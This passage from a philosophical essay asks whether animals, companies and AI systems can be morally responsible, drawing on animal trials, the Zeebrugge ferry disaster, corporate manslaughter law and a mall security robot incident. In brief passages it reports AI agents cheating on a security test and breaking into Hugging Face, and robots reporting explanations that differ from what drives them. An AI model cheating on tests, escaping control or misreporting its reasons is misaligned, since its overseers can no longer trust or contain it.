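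Ostojić and colleagues acknowledge that the presence of the experimenter, a stranger, might have made dogs forget the command. They also note that when a dog hesitated, the experimenter tapped near the food, which the dog could have taken as permission to eat it. Both studies show that the guilty look is poor evidence of guilt, but neither shows that dogs never feel guilty.

This matters for McGeer's idea that blame can help build the capacity it presupposes. The father's reproach on the train drew the boy's attention to the other passengers, but a dog that looks just as sorry when it has done nothing wrong may have noticed only that its owner is angry. Similarly, if a chatbot apologises whenever a user complains, and does so just as readily for mistakes it didn't make, we can learn very little from its apologies about whether it recognises having done wrong.

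### Can an animal be responsible?

Some philosophers see evidence beyond the guilty look that animals act morally. Suppose an elephant tries to lift a dying companion to her feet. Mark Rowlands, in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), argues that an animal can act out of concern for another, and that this is acting for a moral reason even if the animal can't state it. But he doesn't think animals deserve praise or blame for what they do, because they don't understand their motives well enough to assess them. The elephant can't ask herself whether she ought to act on her concern. Rowlands calls such animals moral subjects, but not moral agents.

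Asia Ferrin disagrees. In *Nonhuman Animals Are Morally Responsible* (2019), she starts from the view that responsibility depends on quality of will, and argues that some animals have the capacities that moral action requires. Her case is strongest when it draws on people who act well without thinking. If a woman pulls a stranger's child out of the way of a bus, we admire her concern just as much if she had no time to reflect. This suggests that the elephant doesn't need to reflect either.

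A defender of Rowlands can answer that the woman is able to reflect even if she doesn't do so at the bus stop. She could later explain what she did, or come to see that she had been reckless. The elephant's inability to do this seems a good reason not to hold her answerable. It is less clearly a reason not to admire her, and Shoemaker's distinctions allow us to admire an agent we don't hold answerable. If the elephant really cares about her companion, the rescue may express something like character, even though nobody can ask her to justify it.

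Blame is harder to extend than praise. The elephant needs only to care about one companion to do something admirable. But a dog that bites a child may never have understood that the child's pain was a reason not to bite, which is different from understanding this and not caring. Animals also differ greatly in their mental capacities, so Jon Garthoff's *Animal Punishment and the Conditions of Responsibility* (2020) sorts them by those capacities and asks what kind of punishment, if any, could be appropriate for each group. A scolding would be useless for a shark, but it might make sense for an animal that can learn what its companions will tolerate.

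These arguments do little to support praising a machine unless it has something that works like the elephant's concern. Ferrin asks us to drop the requirement of reflection, but current chatbots are, if anything, better at producing reflections than at giving evidence that they care. Someone who accepted her argument might find it easier to praise an elephant than a chatbot, even if the chatbot could write an essay on compassion.

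### From the pig to its owner

Philosophers argue about whether an animal can be responsible, but in law the question is mostly who was supposed to be looking after it. In the book of Exodus, an ox that gores someone to death must be stoned, but its owner goes free unless he knew that the ox was in the habit of goring and failed to keep it in. In that case, he faces death too.

Medieval French courts usually treated the owner of a homicidal pig as blameless, although he lost the pig, but they made exceptions for carelessness. In 1499 a court near Chartres hanged a pig for killing a small child and fined the couple who owned it eighteen francs for neglecting the girl, who was in their care. In 1567 a court at Senlis condemned a sow for killing a baby girl and forbade local people to let such animals run loose, on pain of a fine. The judges still punished the animals, but they had also begun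 to deal with the people who could prevent such deaths.

English law also proceeded against the animal or object itself. Under the rule of deodand, which Parliament abolished in 1846, the Crown could take a horse, a cart or anything else that had caused someone's death. The courts meanwhile developed rules on when keepers are liable. Under the traditional common-law rule, someone who keeps a wild animal such as a tiger is liable for the harm it does even if he has taken every precaution. The keeper of a tame animal is liable in the same way only if he knew that this particular animal was dangerous. Many American states go further and make dog owners liable even for a first bite.

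The dog may still die. Friedland compares the medieval executions with the modern practice of putting down dogs that attack people, and Executed Today notes that some of these dogs even get a court hearing. The hearing is about whether the dog is too dangerous to live or whether something milder, such as a muzzle, would be enough. This is Strawson's objective attitude in legal form, since the court is deciding how to manage the dog and not what the dog deserves. (Some of the neighbours may still want revenge, if they resemble the people who read about sharks.)

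A pig's owner, unlike the pig, can compensate a family, mend a fence and buy insurance. But as with the company behind the delivery robot, having to pay doesn't show that anyone deserves resentment. The tiger's keeper is liable even if he was careful.

### Dogs, wolves and AI agents

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, want to apply this way of thinking to AI. Their "canine agentic framework", described in Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, draws on medieval English law about dogs, foxes and wolves. It sorts AI systems by how much risk they pose and whether others can hold a person or organisation accountable for them.

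| | Someone is accountable | Nobody clearly is |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives business advice | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers copy and modify |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients or drives a car | Wolf: agents that earn money, write software and create more agents without oversight |

The framework's example of a Pomeranian is MyCity, a real chatbot that New York City launched in 2024. It told business owners, among other things, that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody had programmed it to give these answers, but under the framework the city would still have to correct them and compensate anyone they harmed. An AI system classed as a pit bull needs closer regulation, and the hospital or manufacturer behind it can be liable when something goes wrong.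 Systems classed as foxes are largely tolerable, though someone who releases a malicious model on purpose, or with extreme carelessness, could still be liable.

Wolves are the difficult case because they have no owner. The medieval English exterminated them, but the Harvard group doesn't necessarily recommend that for AI. It wants regulation to keep ownerless, high-risk agents away from anything dangerous. Weinstock suggests digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner and permissions. If an agent can't be traced to anyone, he would make the agent itself legally liable, as corporations are, perhaps with an industry-funded insurance pool to compensate victims.

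The framework concerns risk and legal responsibility, so it applies whether or not the agents deserve blame. According to Harvard Magazine, the medieval categories weren't moral judgments either. The analogy therefore requires only the conditions that justify holding an owner liable, which are that the owner can influence what the animal does, gains from keeping it and can pay damages. Companies that run AI systems usually meet all three conditions.

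It is less clear that the two factors identify the wolves correctly. In the magazine's example, from July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their behaviour surprised their makers, but everyone knows whose agents they were, so by the framework's own test they look more like escaped pit bulls. Losing control of an animal is different from never having owned it, and the law on dangerous animals traditionally holds the keeper liable for this kind of escape.

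Other writers have used dogs to argue for a conclusion about moral responsibility, which is much harder to support. John Sullins, in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, notes that people praise a guide dog as well as its trainer. Breeders and trainers have shaped the dog to serve human purposes, so it is a technology in a broad sense, and we might be able to give a robot a share of the credit in the same way. Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, accepts that the dog bears some responsibility but denies that a robot could. She argues that a trainer works with a nature the dog already has, whereas engineers create the robot's nature from nothing, so they are responsible for whatever it does.

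Balogh considers the reply that machines can now learn for themselves. She answers by citing Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio's *Why Robots Should Not Be Treated Like Animals* (2018), which argues that people completely understand a robot's circuitry and wrote its software, and that even a learning machine depends on designers to set it up and trainers to teach it. Learning machines do still depend on designers and trainers, which is a good reason to hold designers to account. But understanding the circuits doesn't allow anyone to foresee what a trained system will do, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed. A developer may be less able to predict its AI agent's behavior than a shepherd is to predict his dog's.

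Having a nature that nobody designed also seems to be the wrong test of responsibility. Nobody designed the mosquito's nature, and we don't hold mosquitoes responsible for malaria. Balogh's reply to the suggestion that natural selection "designed" the dog has a similar problem. She argues that we can't show any intention behind evolution, so there is nothing except the dog to hold responsible. But it doesn't follow that the dog is responsible, because perhaps nobody is. The same possibility worries people who write about responsibility gaps in machines.

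Johnson and Verdicchio's point about design is more useful for deciding who should pay. Nobody built the dog, so the law has to hold its keeper liable for a bite. A robot has a maker as well as an owner, and the maker may be the only one who could have prevented the harm. If the law applied the rule for dogs to robots unchanged, a family would have to pay for harm their household robot caused through a fault they couldn't have found.

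Balogh also worries that someone who hijacked a spouse's self-driving car to collect on the life insurance might try to blame the car, and that states might do the same with military robots. Ordinary owner liability isn't open to this abuse, because an owner can't shift liability to the dog. Weinstock's proposal for wolves comes closer to allowing it. If an untraceable agent carried its own liability, a company with a risky agent would have a reason to make it untraceable. Compulsory tags would help, but mainly if the law also punished people for releasing an agent without one.

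## The ferry company and corporate blame

Medieval courts could hang a pig, but the pig couldn't explain itself or apologize. Companies explain themselves, apologize, pay compensation and change how they work, and people resent them almost as readily as they resent one another. Yet a company probably feels nothing, which makes it more like a machine than a pig is. If a company can really be to blame, a lack of feelings may not rule out blaming an AI system either. But people carry out everything a company does, so it is hard to say what the company itself could be guilty of.

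### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On the evening of 6 March 1987, the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge, Belgium, with its bow doors open. Water rushed in and the ship capsized just outside the harbour. Rescue craft arrived within fifteen minutes, according to Douglas's *Master or Servant*, but 193 passengers and crew died.

The assistant bosun, Mark Stanley, should have closed the doors. KentOnline's *Zeebrugge ferry disaster* recounts that he had fallen asleep in his cabin and woke in darkness as the ship was capsizing. The chief officer was supposed to make sure the doors were shut, but he was also supposed to be on the bridge at sailing time. The captain, David Lewry, couldn't see the doors from there and assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. Captains in the fleet had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, and some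 managers ashore had treated the request as a joke.

Mr Justice Sheen, who led the official inquiry, found individual crew members at fault. He also condemned the ferry company, Townsend Thoresen, writing that "from top to bottom the body corporate was infected with the disease of sloppiness".

In 1989 prosecutors charged the company, by then called P&O European Ferries, and seven people with manslaughter. The company argued that only a human being could commit this crime. The judge, Sir Michael Turner, rejected the argument. But in October 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*, he ruled that there was too little evidence to convict the company or five of the seven individuals, including the captain. The prosecution then dropped its case against the chief officer and the assistant bosun, ending the trial.

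The company escaped conviction because of the identification doctrine. An English court could find a company guilty of manslaughter only if it first found a guilty person senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind". It couldn't add up the smaller failings of several people. The sailor who slept through his duty was much too junior, and the judge saw no evidence that anyone senior enough had been negligent in the way the crime required. This rule favours large companies, because the people who run them are rarely involved in tasks like closing a ship's doors.

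Ferry safety law changed quickly. By 1990 the government could cite in Parliament a new Merchant Shipping Act and at least eight sets of regulations (Hansard, 1990). The criminal law took much longer. The Law Commission's *Involuntary Manslaughter* (1996) recommended reform, and Bennetto reported in the Independent that the Commission had proposed an offence of "corporate killing" with an unlimited fine. The proposal had not become law by 2000, when the Court of Appeal confirmed the old rule in a case about a rail crash. LCCSA's *Attorney-General's Reference (No.2 of 1999)* (2000), a note from an association of London solicitors, reports the ruling that a company couldn't be guilty of manslaughter by gross negligence unless a guilty human being was identified.

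Parliament finally passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act in 2007. An organisation now commits the offence if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and falls far below what anyone could reasonably expect of it. Senior managers must have played a substantial part in the failure, but prosecutors don't have to prove that any one of them committed manslaughter. Courts can order the organisation to fix the problem and publicise its conviction.

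The Act lets a court condemn the way an organisation works, as Sheen had done. But medieval courts also condemned pigs, so the change in the law doesn't settle whether companies deserve blame.

### How a company could be responsible

Philosophers had already begun to argue that they do. Peter French, in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), pointed out that a company has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart showing who decides what and rules for recognising when a decision is the company's. He imagined three executives of Gulf Oil voting on whether to join a uranium cartel. One might vote yes because he has taken a bribe. But if the vote follows the company's procedures and fits its policies, Gulf Oil has joined the cartel, and has done so for its own reasons, such as profit, rather than his.

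French's account explains how a company could have intentions, but a shark might have intentions too. Philip Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), which uses the Herald as an example, asks for more. Pettit thinks an agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions:

- It faces a choice in which something good or bad, or right or wrong, is at stake.
- It has the understanding and the evidence to judge its options in those terms.
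- It has enough control to choose on the basis of that judgment.

Any company that is an agent will often face such choices. It can also judge them, because a board can vote on whether a ship is safe enough to sail just as it votes on whether a route is profitable. Control is harder to establish, since closing the doors was Stanley's job and the company could not physically do it itself. Pettit answers with the example of water boiling in a sealed flask. A single molecule cracks the glass, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, a company can arrange for somebody to close the doors without controlling who does it or how. The employee is responsible for doing the job, and the company is responsible for the arrangements.

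The comparison fits the Herald rather well. In 1983 its sister ship, the Pride of Free Enterprise, had also sailed with its doors open because its assistant bosun had fallen asleep. If nobody has to confirm that the doors are shut, a ferry will sooner or later leave with them open, whoever has the job of shutting them.

### Three directors and a ship

When we say that a company judges something, we might still just mean that most of its members do. Anthony Quinton held that to say the industrial working class is determined to resist a law is just to say that all or most workers are. Christian List, who developed the theory of group agents with Pettit, quotes Quinton in *Group Responsibility* (2019) and agrees that this view may be right about a social class. He thinks it is wrong about an organised group, and a small voting problem shows why.

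Suppose three directors will repair a ship only if it is unsafe and the repair is affordable.

| | Is the ship unsafe? | Is the repair affordable? | Should we repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on all three questions, their minutes will record that the ship is unsafe, that the company can afford to repair it, that the company repairs unsafe ships when it can afford to, and that it won't repair this one. They can avoid this contradiction by voting only on the first two questions and letting those answers decide the third. The company will then repair the ship, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't.

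A group can even reach a conclusion that none of its members accept. List describes a court of three judges who must decide whether someone is liable for breaking a contract. The defendant is liable only if he did the act, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each judge answers no to a different one of these questions and yes to the other two, so each thinks the defendant isn't liable. But every question gets a majority of yes votes, so a court that reasons from those votes will find him liable. List also cites a general result that a democratic group must sometimes adopt a view most of its members reject in order to keep its views on connected questions consistent.

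Now suppose that the directors do vote on the repair itself, leave the ship as she is, and she sinks. B thought the company couldn't afford the repair, and C thought the ship was safe. If both had reasonable grounds, there may be little to blame either of them for, and A voted the right way. Yet the company had concluded, by its own votes, that the ship was unsafe and the repair affordable, and it still sent her to sea. A passenger's widow could resent the company for knowing the danger and doing nothing when it could have acted, which isn't true of B or C. (She might also ask why none of the three noticed what their minutes said.)

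The example shows that a company's judgments can differ from its members', but not that the company understands why it is wrong to drown people. List thinks an organisation can have procedures for making moral judgments, and there is no obvious reason why it couldn't. But three coin tosses could produce the same pattern of yeses and noes as a vote on whether a risk is acceptable. The vote counts as a moral judgment only because the people voting know what a drowned passenger has lost.

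By Sheen's account, Townsend Thoresen's trouble was bad management from top to bottom, not inconsistent minutes. This creates a problem for Pettit and List, because the worse a company's procedures are, the less able it may be to judge what it is doing. A sufficiently sloppy company might therefore not be fit to be held responsible at all. List accepts this possibility. He proposes that a powerful organisation should get its charter or licence only if it has procedures that make it fit to be held responsible, which would have barred Townsend Thoresen from running ferries if it had none.

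He and Pettit also suggest that holding an organisation responsible can help it become fit to be held responsible, and McGeer makes a similar claim about people. This seems more plausible for a company than for a spam filter, because when newspapers condemn a ferry company, its managers can understand what they did wrong, feel ashamed and write new rules.

List thinks that if an unforeseeable crush in a town centre injures people and nobody has been careless, nobody is responsible, just as nobody is responsible for an earthquake. He therefore doesn't argue for blaming companies merely to fill a responsibility gap. The case for blaming a company has to come from what the company is like.

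### Guilt and punishment

Many people will still think that companies lack something that blame requires. Amy Sepinwall argues that an agent has to be capable of emotions such as guilt to be a proper target of blame, and that companies have no emotions of their own. Employees may feel terrible about what their company did, but that guilt belongs to them and not to the company.

Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess reply in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017) that a company can have something that works like guilt. A guilty person recognises that she did wrong, and this moves her to apologise, make amends and behave differently, even when she loses something by doing so. A company's procedures could lead it to do the same. On their view, moral agency depends on having a state that plays this role, whether or not it feels like anything.

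To have anything like guilt, a company would have to respond differently when it had actually done wrong, and keep its new rules after press coverage ended. Apologies wouldn't be enough, since a press office can issue them whether or not the company has done wrong, just as Horowitz's dogs gave the guilty look whether or not they had misbehaved.

Even then, it would be very different from what happened to Mark Stanley. He admitted his failure to the inquiry, and KentOnline reports that the disaster haunted him and damaged his health, his working life and his family. He died at 58. A company can install a warning light on every bridge without suffering in this way. Companies are therefore poor targets if the point of blame is to make wrongdoers feel the wrong they did, but if the point is to get them to admit it and put it right, a company may be a better target than a sailor, because its rules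 can last longer than a person's remorse.

Sepinwall's objection is still serious for anyone who accepts Shoemaker's view of anger, because Björnsson and Hess's account doesn't obviously give the company a point of view from which to appreciate the victim's. But the company can draw on its employees' empathy. When a bereaved father speaks at a shareholders' meeting, people in the room can understand him and have the power to act on that understanding. It is harder to say whether this makes his anger at the company fitting, or only his anger at those people.

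Other objections concern punishment. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, point out that people who did nothing wrong, such as cleaners, customers and shareholders, bear part of the cost of a fine. Pettit argues that finding the whole company responsible gives shareholders a reason to watch the board more closely. The legal scholar John Hasnas accepts that this works, as collective punishment often does, but objects that it is unjust.

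Punishing the company can hurt its cleaners, who, unlike its shareholders, didn't choose to share in its profits and risks. But sending a father to prison also hurts his children, and most people don't conclude that he was innocent or that the court shouldn't have sentenced him. Harm to bystanders is a good reason to prefer sanctions that hurt fewer of them, and an order to repair the fleet may harm the cleaners less than a ruinous fine. Such harm is a much weaker reason to think the company did nothing blameworthy.

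Velasquez has also worried that if we punish the company, the people who did wrong will escape. List replies that blaming a company adds to the blame of individuals rather than replacing it. People can still be responsible for carrying out its decisions, for authorising them or for designing the organisation badly. In the Herald case, the danger was instead that the company would escape. Brightmine's *Penalising corporate killers* quotes Home Secretary Jack Straw admitting that organisations had too often escaped liability for errors that would have led to an individual's conviction.

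Pettit fears that if companies can't be responsible, people will set them up to do things that nobody has to answer for. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that anyone who founds a company for that purpose is responsible for doing so. But Townsend Thoresen wasn't founded for that purpose. Its managers gradually let it become dangerous without meaning to, which seems to be a more common way for companies to cause deaths.

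### From companies to AI

Writers on robots have often treated companies as a precedent. Gabriel Hallevy, for example, argued that since criminal law already applies to companies, which are abstract, it would be unreasonable to exclude AI systems, which imitate human attributes much better. As it stands, this argument is weak because it doesn't identify which feature of companies makes them responsible or show that AI systems share it.

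List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) does better, because it begins with a shared feature. A group agent and an autonomous AI system can both be minimal intentional agents, with states that represent how things are, states that represent goals, and the ability to act on both. Both can do things that we can't fully attribute to any human. Da Silva's reply to List, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, gives the example of a medical tool that keeps learning from patients' data and changes its diagnoses in ways its developers couldn't have predicted. It could misdiagnose someone even if everyone who built, bought and used it was careful.

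List applies the same conditions for responsibility to AI systems as to companies. These conditions, which are variants of Pettit's, are moral judgment that guides what the system does, access to the relevant information, and control. He thinks such a system is at least conceptually possible. He would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes work, including much of medicine, finance and war, only if it meets these conditions or somebody has agreed in advance to be liable for what it does.

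Feelings are not among these conditions. List believes that companies have no conscious experiences and therefore no rights except those that serve people's interests, but he still thinks they can be responsible. An AI system without feelings could be in the same position.

Bhargava and Velasquez wrote before List's article appeared, but their argument applies to it. They think companies can't serve as a model for AI because a company consists of people and acts through them. Most of the reasons for and against blaming companies depend on this:

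| Consideration | In a company | In an AI system, according to Bhargava and Velasquez |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Members have a reason to keep one another in check | It has no members to deter |
| Harm to the innocent | Cleaners, customers and shareholders bear some of the cost | It has no innocent members to harm |
| Individuals who escape | Those who carried out the act may go free | Nobody carried out the act on its behalf |
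| Neglect of individuals | People may put the company's good ahead of its members' | A computer chip has no interests to neglect |
| The sting of blame | Somebody feels it, usually the shareholders | Nobody feels it, at least for now |

They also compare what happens when people change their minds. If a racist programmer writes a mortgage-approval program and later gives up his racism, the program will go on discriminating. If all the members of a racist company gave up their racism, they would start to remove its racist policies. The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, since a company can follow a bad old rule for years because nobody has looked at it. But its members can at least realize what is wrong with the rule while they are applying it.

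Some of the entries in the table are less convincing. Switching off a medical AI system could harm patients who depend on it, even though they aren't members of it. And people can certainly escape blame by shifting it to a machine. Bhargava and Velasquez say that humans remain responsible for designing an AI system but don't take part in its particular acts. That may be true of a system working entirely alone, but when a hospital uses an AI system to diagnose patients, its staff read the results and decide what to do.

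It is also odd to cite the shareholders' losses in favour of blaming companies, because a shareholder who loses money on P&O isn't P&O. If his loss can count as the company's punishment, it isn't clear why a fine on a developer couldn't count as its AI system's punishment. Most people would say that the developer's fine punishes only the developer, and a fine on P&O may likewise punish only the shareholders.

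Bhargava and Velasquez also argue that companies are doubtful candidates for blame at all. They say that if a company's members are responsible for what it did, the company had no choice, because it can act only as its members direct. On this view, the company is like someone whose brain an evil neuroscientist has rewired. But the neuroscientist interferes from outside, while directors who follow the company's procedures are part of how it decides. List compares a company's members to parts of a brain. A person can't act without her cerebellum, but we don't think this excuses what she does.

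Can a company be responsible for a harm when none of its members is? Bhargava and Velasquez imagine a Mafia boss who plans to kill a rival at a wedding. Before he can, the toddler in his arms fires a real gun, thinking it is a toy, and kills the rival. The boss wanted the death that the toddler caused, but he didn't murder anyone. Likewise, a company's bad intentions don't make it responsible for a harm its employees cause unless those intentions brought the harm about in the right way. This is a fair demand, and Pettit's flask is an attempt to meet it. The link is easy to find in the case of the three directors, where the ship went to sea unrepaired because the company had decided not to repair it.

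They also complain that theories of corporate responsibility leave no room for excuses. If a foreign agent planted at BP had caused its oil spill, BP wouldn't be to blame, but they think these theories can't explain why. List's conditions seem to explain it. He requires an act to come from the agent's own intentional states and not from something like a muscle spasm, and sabotage is a reasonable corporate counterpart of a spasm.

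Bhargava and Velasquez ask for a harder example, in which a company has an excuse for a decision that its members' own attitudes don't fully explain. The voting example can supply one. Suppose three directors will let a ship sail only if its hull is sound and its crew is large enough. A thinks both conditions are met, B only the first and C only the second. Each condition has a majority, so the company lets the ship sail, although B and C wouldn't have. If the hull fails because a surveyor forged his report, the company has an excuse, since it lacked information it had reasonably tried to get.

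So companies may well be responsible agents. But this helps List's case for AI less than it might seem, because some of his claims rely on the example of companies much more than others.

The claim that some AI systems are minimal intentional agents doesn't depend on facts about companies, because the conditions for being one are general. List thinks that even a thermostat can meet them in a very simple way. The possibility of a responsibility gap depends instead on how well people can predict and control AI systems, and the ferry company case provides no evidence about that. Da Silva notes that perhaps nobody controls a learning medical tool as closely as a board controls its company. If so, the gap could be wider for AI than for companies.

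The case of companies only partly supports the claim that an AI system could be fit for blame. It helps answer someone who thinks that only human beings can be responsible, or that every responsible agent must have feelings of its own. But it is a poor guide to how a machine could meet List's first condition. When a company judges that a risk to passengers is unacceptable, it relies on people who already understand why passengers matter. An AI system would have to understand this without any such people inside it. It might be able to, but the evidence would have to come from the system itself. Bhargava and Velasquez draw much the same lesson, and suggest that it may be easier to argue for the responsibility of AI systems directly than by way of companies.

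The same difference affects the dispute about guilt. Someone who thinks responsibility requires empathy might still accept corporate blame, reasoning that a company's members can supply the empathy. That reasoning doesn't extend to an AI system that feels nothing. List treats his three conditions as sufficient for responsibility, so he would deny that the system needs empathy, but he then has to defend that assumption for an agent that neither feels anything nor has members who do.

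List's proposal for regulation borrows most from companies, and Da Silva objects to both parts of it. Requiring moral agency might keep out a medical system that makes fewer mistakes than doctors, even though regulators could test it and withdraw it if it proved dangerous. Making someone liable by agreement is meant to put responsibility where it belongs, but it may put the whole burden on people who, by List's account, aren't fully responsible for the harm. Owners' and managers' roles in a company can make them suitable to bear this burden, but nobody has an equivalent role in an AI system. Da Silva instead suggests no-fault insurance for medical AI, which would compensate patients without anyone having to take the blame.

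The developer or the operator would most plausibly sign such an agreement, and Da Silva points out that this is ordinary corporate responsibility. That makes it less interesting as a theory of AI, but it may still be a sensible rule. Suppose a ferry company let an AI system decide when its ships were ready to sail, and one of them left with its doors open. The passengers' families could hold the company liable under the agreement without proving that the system understood anything. They could also blame the company, as well as claim compensation, if its managers had given the captain no way to check the doors himself.

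## The security robot that ran over a child

A real robot has done roughly what the imaginary delivery robot did. On 7 July 2016 a couple took their sixteen-month-old son to the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. A Knightscope K5 security robot, five feet tall and weighing 300 pounds, was patrolling there at about one mile an hour. According to CNN's *300-pound mall robot runs over toddler* (2016), the boy's mother, Tiffany Teng, said that the robot hit him in the head, knocked him down and rolled over his right foot while she tried to push it back. Her husband pulled the boy free. He had a swollen foot and a scraped leg, but no broken bones.

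Teng complained that "the robot did not stop and it kept moving forward", Farber (2016) reported in *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*. Knightscope (2016) wrote in its incident report that the machine had veered left to avoid the boy, that he had run backwards into it, and that it had then stopped. Teng replied that her son couldn't run backwards. The company added that the sensors had registered no vibration and that the motors hadn't faulted, as they would have if the robot had met an obstacle. This could mean that the robot never ran over him, or that it ran over him without detecting him. The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall* (2016) took it to mean that the robot hadn't detected him.

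Daniel Tigard cites this accident in the second of his two 2021 papers on holding machines responsible. He takes the mother's complaint as a sign that people are already adapting their responsibility practices to machines. She would have made the same complaint about a human guard who walked over a toddler and kept going.

But a runaway shopping trolley would too. Teng screamed "What is that thing!" during the accident, and people don't usually speak of a culprit that way. KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident* quotes her saying afterwards that, as a design for protecting humans, "it failed", and reports that she wanted the robots shut down permanently. These sound like complaints about a dangerous product. The shopping centre took its robots out of service, not only the one that had hit the boy, which Knightscope's report identifies as machine number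 13. In the shark experiments, people thought the attacker deserved to die more than a nearly identical shark did, but nobody seems to have singled out machine 13 in this way.

### Tigard's argument

The accident is therefore weak evidence that people blame machines, but Tigard's main argument doesn't depend on it. He sets it out in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, and it goes roughly as follows:

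1. Our attitudes and practices largely determine who is responsible, as the process view holds.
2. These practices are of several kinds, and people already apply some and withhold others when an agent is unusual, as Shoemaker argues about psychopathy.
3. So an agent can lack much of what an ordinary adult has and still be open to some of them.
4. People can sanction a machine by restricting what it does, rewriting its program or retraining it.
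5. So people can hold machines accountable in a limited sense, although machines aren't moral agents as adults are.

Tigard doesn't fully commit to the first step. He describes the process view and the property view as two ends of a continuum and says that most theorists fall somewhere between them. This makes his position easier to defend, but it also means he can't infer what machines are from how people treat them alone.

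Tigard's use of Shoemaker is awkward. On Shoemaker's view, a man with psychopathy isn't accountable because he can't appreciate another person's anger. A K5 can't appreciate it either, so the comparison seems to rule out the kind of responsibility that Tigard wants to extend to machines. He gets around this by focusing on sanctions rather than resentment. He admits that he departs from Shoemaker, who wrote about human beings, and takes responsibility for any distortion.

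Tigard has two reasons for wanting to extend these practices. One is that sanctions might improve a machine that learns from experience, though he doubts that they would work on an AI system more intelligent than we are. The other is that treating some AI systems as if they mattered morally, and perhaps as something like moral agents, helps us develop morally and keep up our concern for one another. One of his examples is a Google Assistant feature that encourages users to say "please". Rudeness doesn't harm the software, but a child who gets used to barking orders at it may start treating people the same way.

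*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives another practical reason. Some AI agents may have no owner whom anyone can find, so a way to hold the agent itself accountable could be useful if it causes harm. This hardly applies to the K5, since everyone knew who had built it and where it worked.

### The nurse and the spy

Marc Champagne, in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, replies that Tigard has skipped the question of what robots really are. When people explain why they hold someone responsible for a murder, they say that he did it. He became a murderer when he killed someone, not when somebody first called him one. Champagne thinks that good practices of blame are attempts to track such facts, and that no practice can change them.

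His first example is a woman in Quebec who had worked as a nurse for twenty years, sometimes in the operating room. In 2019 health officials noticed that the age listed for her licence number didn't match her own, and they found no evidence that she had a nursing degree. The hospital dismissed her, although nobody had shown that she was bad at her job. The president of Quebec's nursing order called the case very serious because the woman could have harmed patients. Champagne concludes that people care whether someone is a real nurse even if she does everything a nurse does, and he expects them also to care whether a robot is really responsible.

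The example supports his view less than he thinks, because being a nurse depends on a human practice. People treated the woman as a nurse for twenty years. However skilled she was, she wasn't one, because she hadn't met the requirements people had set for becoming a nurse. But nurses wouldn't exist without the institutions that train and license them. A process theorist can say something similar about responsibility.

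In Champagne's second, more direct example, you are on holiday in China when officials arrest you for spying and demand to know where a secret briefcase is. You truthfully say you have no idea, which is also what a spy would say. State television broadcasts the story and more than a billion people blame you, but their blame can't make you know where the briefcase is. Champagne thinks a robot is in the same position because it lacks the mental states that would make it blameworthy, however much its answers sound like a responsible person's. He concludes that being held responsible is not the same as being responsible.

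This refutes the view that blame makes its target responsible if enough people join in, but it doesn't refute the process view as such. De Mesel and Heyndels write in *The Facts and Practices of Moral Responsibility* that followers of Strawson often claim that our practices fix the facts of responsibility, and that many critics think this has an unwelcome consequence. But a practice includes standards as well as verdicts. The rules of football determine what counts as a goal, and eighty thousand fans can still be wrong about whether the ball crossed the line. Our practice of blame likewise allows people to plead that they didn't do it. If the television audience learned the truth about you, their own standards would require them to stop blaming you.

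The traveller also differs from the robot because you are an ordinary adult who didn't do what the officials say you did. If Teng is right, the K5 did roll over her son's foot, and the question is whether it is the kind of thing that could be responsible for doing so. A better test would be a society whose members know exactly how their robots work, agree that the robots feel and understand nothing, and blame them anyway as a settled custom. Their blame wouldn't rest on a factual mistake like the one about the briefcase. A process theorist who accepts that these robots are responsible will struggle to explain why toddlers wouldn't become responsible in the same way. One who denies it has to point to something about the robots that makes the blame unfitting, and that concedes most of what Champagne wants.

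Still, facts about a robot might not settle the matter on their own. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines free will as the capacity to act intentionally, choose between alternatives and control the resulting actions. It treats free will as a descriptive matter and moral responsibility as a normative one. Great apes plausibly have free will in this sense, but few people would hold a chimpanzee morally responsible for biting someone. So someone who knew everything about a robot's abilities would still need a view about which of them matter for responsibility, and a process theorist can say that our practices supply that view.

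### Real and artificial

Champagne also objects that "artificial moral responsibility" is only an imitation. People don't want artificial wood in their living rooms or artificial nurses in their hospitals, he says, and they don't truly mourn characters who die in films. He thinks even a robot that copied us perfectly would still be a copy. If we insisted on treating it as responsible, he argues, we might as well build prisons where robot guards watch over robot inmates who display "as if" remorse.

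But "artificial" can mean two things. An artificial flower isn't a real flower, whereas artificial light is real light. In his comparisons, Champagne assumes that artificial responsibility is like the flower. He is right if robots lack the mental states that responsibility requires, but the comparisons don't show that robots lack them.

He has a better argument about robots that explain themselves. Roboticists have found that the parts of a system that produce the explanations people trust most are not necessarily the parts that make it perform best. A robot could therefore act on one set of principles and report another, telling its users what they want to hear. People also misreport their motives, but we usually have other grounds for thinking that they have motives. This is a good reason not to take a robot's explanation at face value, but it doesn't rule out a robot that explains itself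 accurately.

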